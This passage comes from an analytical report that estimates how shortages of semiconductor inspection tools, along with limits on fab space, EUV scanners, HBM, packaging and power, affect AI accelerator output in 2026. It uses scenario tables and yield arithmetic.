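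A higher package yield raises output whichever input is scarcest, because each package that no longer fails saves two dies, eight memory stacks and a place on the packaging line. The exception is when measured yield rises because inspection rejects doubtful parts too readily, which wastes good dies and stacks before assembly.

The model counts only the wafers used for compute dies and gets about 20 accelerators from each. Chiam and colleagues estimate that shifting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones, about 109,000, would produce roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or about six per wafer. Low yield could hardly explain so large a gap. Their wafer figure presumably includes wafers for the processors and networking chips that each GPU needs, so a forecast of complete AI systems would have to account for those chips' yields too.

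### Three scenarios for inspection

The figures above assume that every factory has all the inspection tools it needs. In the second scenario, the new factory opens on time, but its inspection tools arrive two quarters late. Its engineers make no progress on yield for those six months, and then yield rises along the usual curve. The factory makes 3.6 million good dies in its first year instead of 4.2 million.

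In the third scenario, the established factories inspect every twentieth lot instead of every tenth. In the earlier example of a faulty etching tool, that change exposed about 120 more wafers to each fault. If ten such faults occur each month for every 30,000 wafers and each ruins every die it reaches, the established factories lose 4% of their good dies.

The table shows a year's output in a scenario where packaging is the scarcest input and in one where compute dies are. The second scenario has enough HBM and packaging for 13 million packages. The third row shows a harsher version of the second scenario, in which the new factory can't open at all until its inspection tools arrive.

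| Scenario | Packaging is scarcest at first | Compute dies are scarcest |
|---|---|---|
| Ample inspection tools | 10.9 million | 11.6 million |
| Tools six months late, new factory opens on time | 10.9 million (no loss) | 11.3 million (−2.5%) |
| Tools six months late, new factory waits for them | 10.5 million (−4%) | 10.5 million (−9%) |
| Thinner sampling in established factories | 10.9 million (no loss) | 11.2 million (−3%) |

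Whether slower learning or thinner sampling reduces accelerator output depends on which flow is scarcest. When packaging is scarcest, the factories make about 6% more good dies than can be packaged, and that surplus absorbs the dies lost to either one.

When dies are scarce, the loss of supply depends most on whether the new factory can open without the missing tools. Waiting for them reduces supply nearly four times as much as opening on time and improving yield slowly. The evidence from 2026 favours the case where the factory opens on time, since KLA reported in July that some new factories were on schedule despite the shortage ("The 2026 shortage of inspection tools"). Even this case probably overstates the loss, because a factory missing a fifth of its inspection tools can still find many of its problems with the rest.

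The share of wafers from new factories also matters. It is 20% in these scenarios, but if it were 50%, slow learning would reduce output by about 7% instead of 2.5%. An industry that expands quickly is therefore more exposed to late inspection tools than one that relies on established lines. For thinner sampling, the main uncertainty is the number of faults. With one fault a month instead of ten, the loss would be about 0.3%.

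The same reasoning applies to memory. If HBM were the scarcest input and memory makers lost 4% of their good stacks by inspecting smaller samples, accelerator output would fall by 4%. Packaging lines have less room for error, because a drop in package yield from 95% to 94% reduces output by about 1% whichever input is scarcest.

These losses would be hard to see in published data. New computing capacity is growing 2.5 times a year, so a 3% loss sets the industry back by about 12 days and a 9% loss by a little over five weeks. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales estimates run from about a third below the central figure to half above it, so a forecaster could leave out inspection entirely and still get a total well within that margin.

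### Inspection beside the other limits

Forecasters disagreed in 2026 about which input was scarcest. In August, the research firm Omdia said HBM and advanced packaging would limit supply until at least 2027, and reported that TSMC's dedicated packaging lines were full (Cyprus Mail, *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*, 2026). Chiam and colleagues had written in March that packaging was tight but easing. They thought TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make, so full packaging lines don't necessarily mean that packaging limits output.

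| Limit | Position in 2026 | What companies can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Factory space | TSMC can't meet 3-nanometre demand for about two years; large new memory factories open in late 2027 or 2028 | Run existing lines harder, move some steps to other factories, take wafers from phones |
| EUV lithography | About 70 scanners a year, rising to just over 100 by 2030 | Use faster scanners, get more good chips from each wafer |
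| HBM | Short until at least 2027 | Take DRAM from consumer products, build shorter stacks |
| Packaging | Full at TSMC, but with some alternatives | Use Amkor, ASE or Intel |
| Electricity | AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide | Generate power on site |
| Inspection tools | KLA nearly sold out in the first half, then growing quickly | Inspect fewer lots and accept a lower yield |

Factory space is the hardest of these to get around in the short run. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year. He says Applied Materials and Lam Research are expanding their output of other chipmaking tools, but chipmakers have nowhere to put them. Lam has also warned that clean-room space could hold back equipment spending in 2027. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026.

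Over a longer period, EUV scanners look much scarcer than inspection tools. Patel expects ASML's output to rise from about 70 scanners to 80 in 2027, or 14%, and doubts that its suppliers could support a much faster increase. Applied Materials expected its process-control sales to grow by more than 50% in 2026. Dollar sales and machine counts aren't directly comparable, and newer scanners are faster, but the difference is large. Patel also expects chipmakers to have about 700 EUV scanners by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that would be enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if the scanners made nothing else.

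If the yield of 3-nanometre dies rose from 67% to 74%, a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators would need about 50,000 wafers at that node instead of 55,000. That would save about 100,000 of the 2 million EUV passes, so the same scanners could support a little over 5% more computing capacity. Inspection is therefore likely to become more valuable if lithography becomes the main limit, even if inspection tools are plentiful.

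Memory makers have a financial reason not to relieve the HBM shortage quickly. Chiam and colleagues point out that ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins are close to or above those of HBM. HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. A memory maker that improves its DRAM yield could therefore sell the extra dies as ordinary memory, which wouldn't change accelerator output.

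Electricity is outside the three-flow model because it limits how many accelerators companies can run, not how many they can make. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's worldwide power draw to that of New York state. If data centres ran out of power, better inspection would only add to the number of idle chips. Patel thinks power is easier to expand than chip production, partly because its supply chains are simpler.

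Other forecasts look at limits that change more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow as AI companies come to depend on new data centres and chip factories that take longer to build. A slow yield ramp would add to that delay. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, finds that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep manufacturing from providing more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. That is about 30 trillion H100s running for a year, so the limit is far too high to affect production this decade.

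### More computing power from each chip

Total computing power can hold steady or rise even when the number of accelerators falls, if each chip is more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. Over a longer period, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

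At that rate, a little over three weeks of progress in chip performance would make up for a 3% loss of units. But most of that progress would have happened anyway. If a factory loses 3% of its accelerators to inspection problems, it still supplies 3% less new computing power than it would have. The loss is hard to notice because better chips keep the total rising.

The loss is offset only if the shortage leads companies to do something they otherwise wouldn't. For example, a chip designer might move scarce wafers to a newer product sooner. Suppose the new chip provides 40% more computing power per unit of silicon but has a 20% lower yield because production is just starting. Each wafer would still provide 12% more computing power than before. Forecasters who look only at yield would count the move as a setback.

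Gains per chip can also exaggerate gains per wafer, because new accelerators often contain more silicon. Dean expected Rubin to have six times the raw performance of an H100 but 2.4 times the die area, or 2.5 times the performance per unit of area. A forecast based on performance per chip has to allow for the extra silicon.

Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and communication between chips, which Epoch AI includes in its measure of capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6 times worldwide in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. An accelerator that ships with less HBM because good stacks are scarce could lose more of its capacity to run agents than its arithmetic speed suggests.
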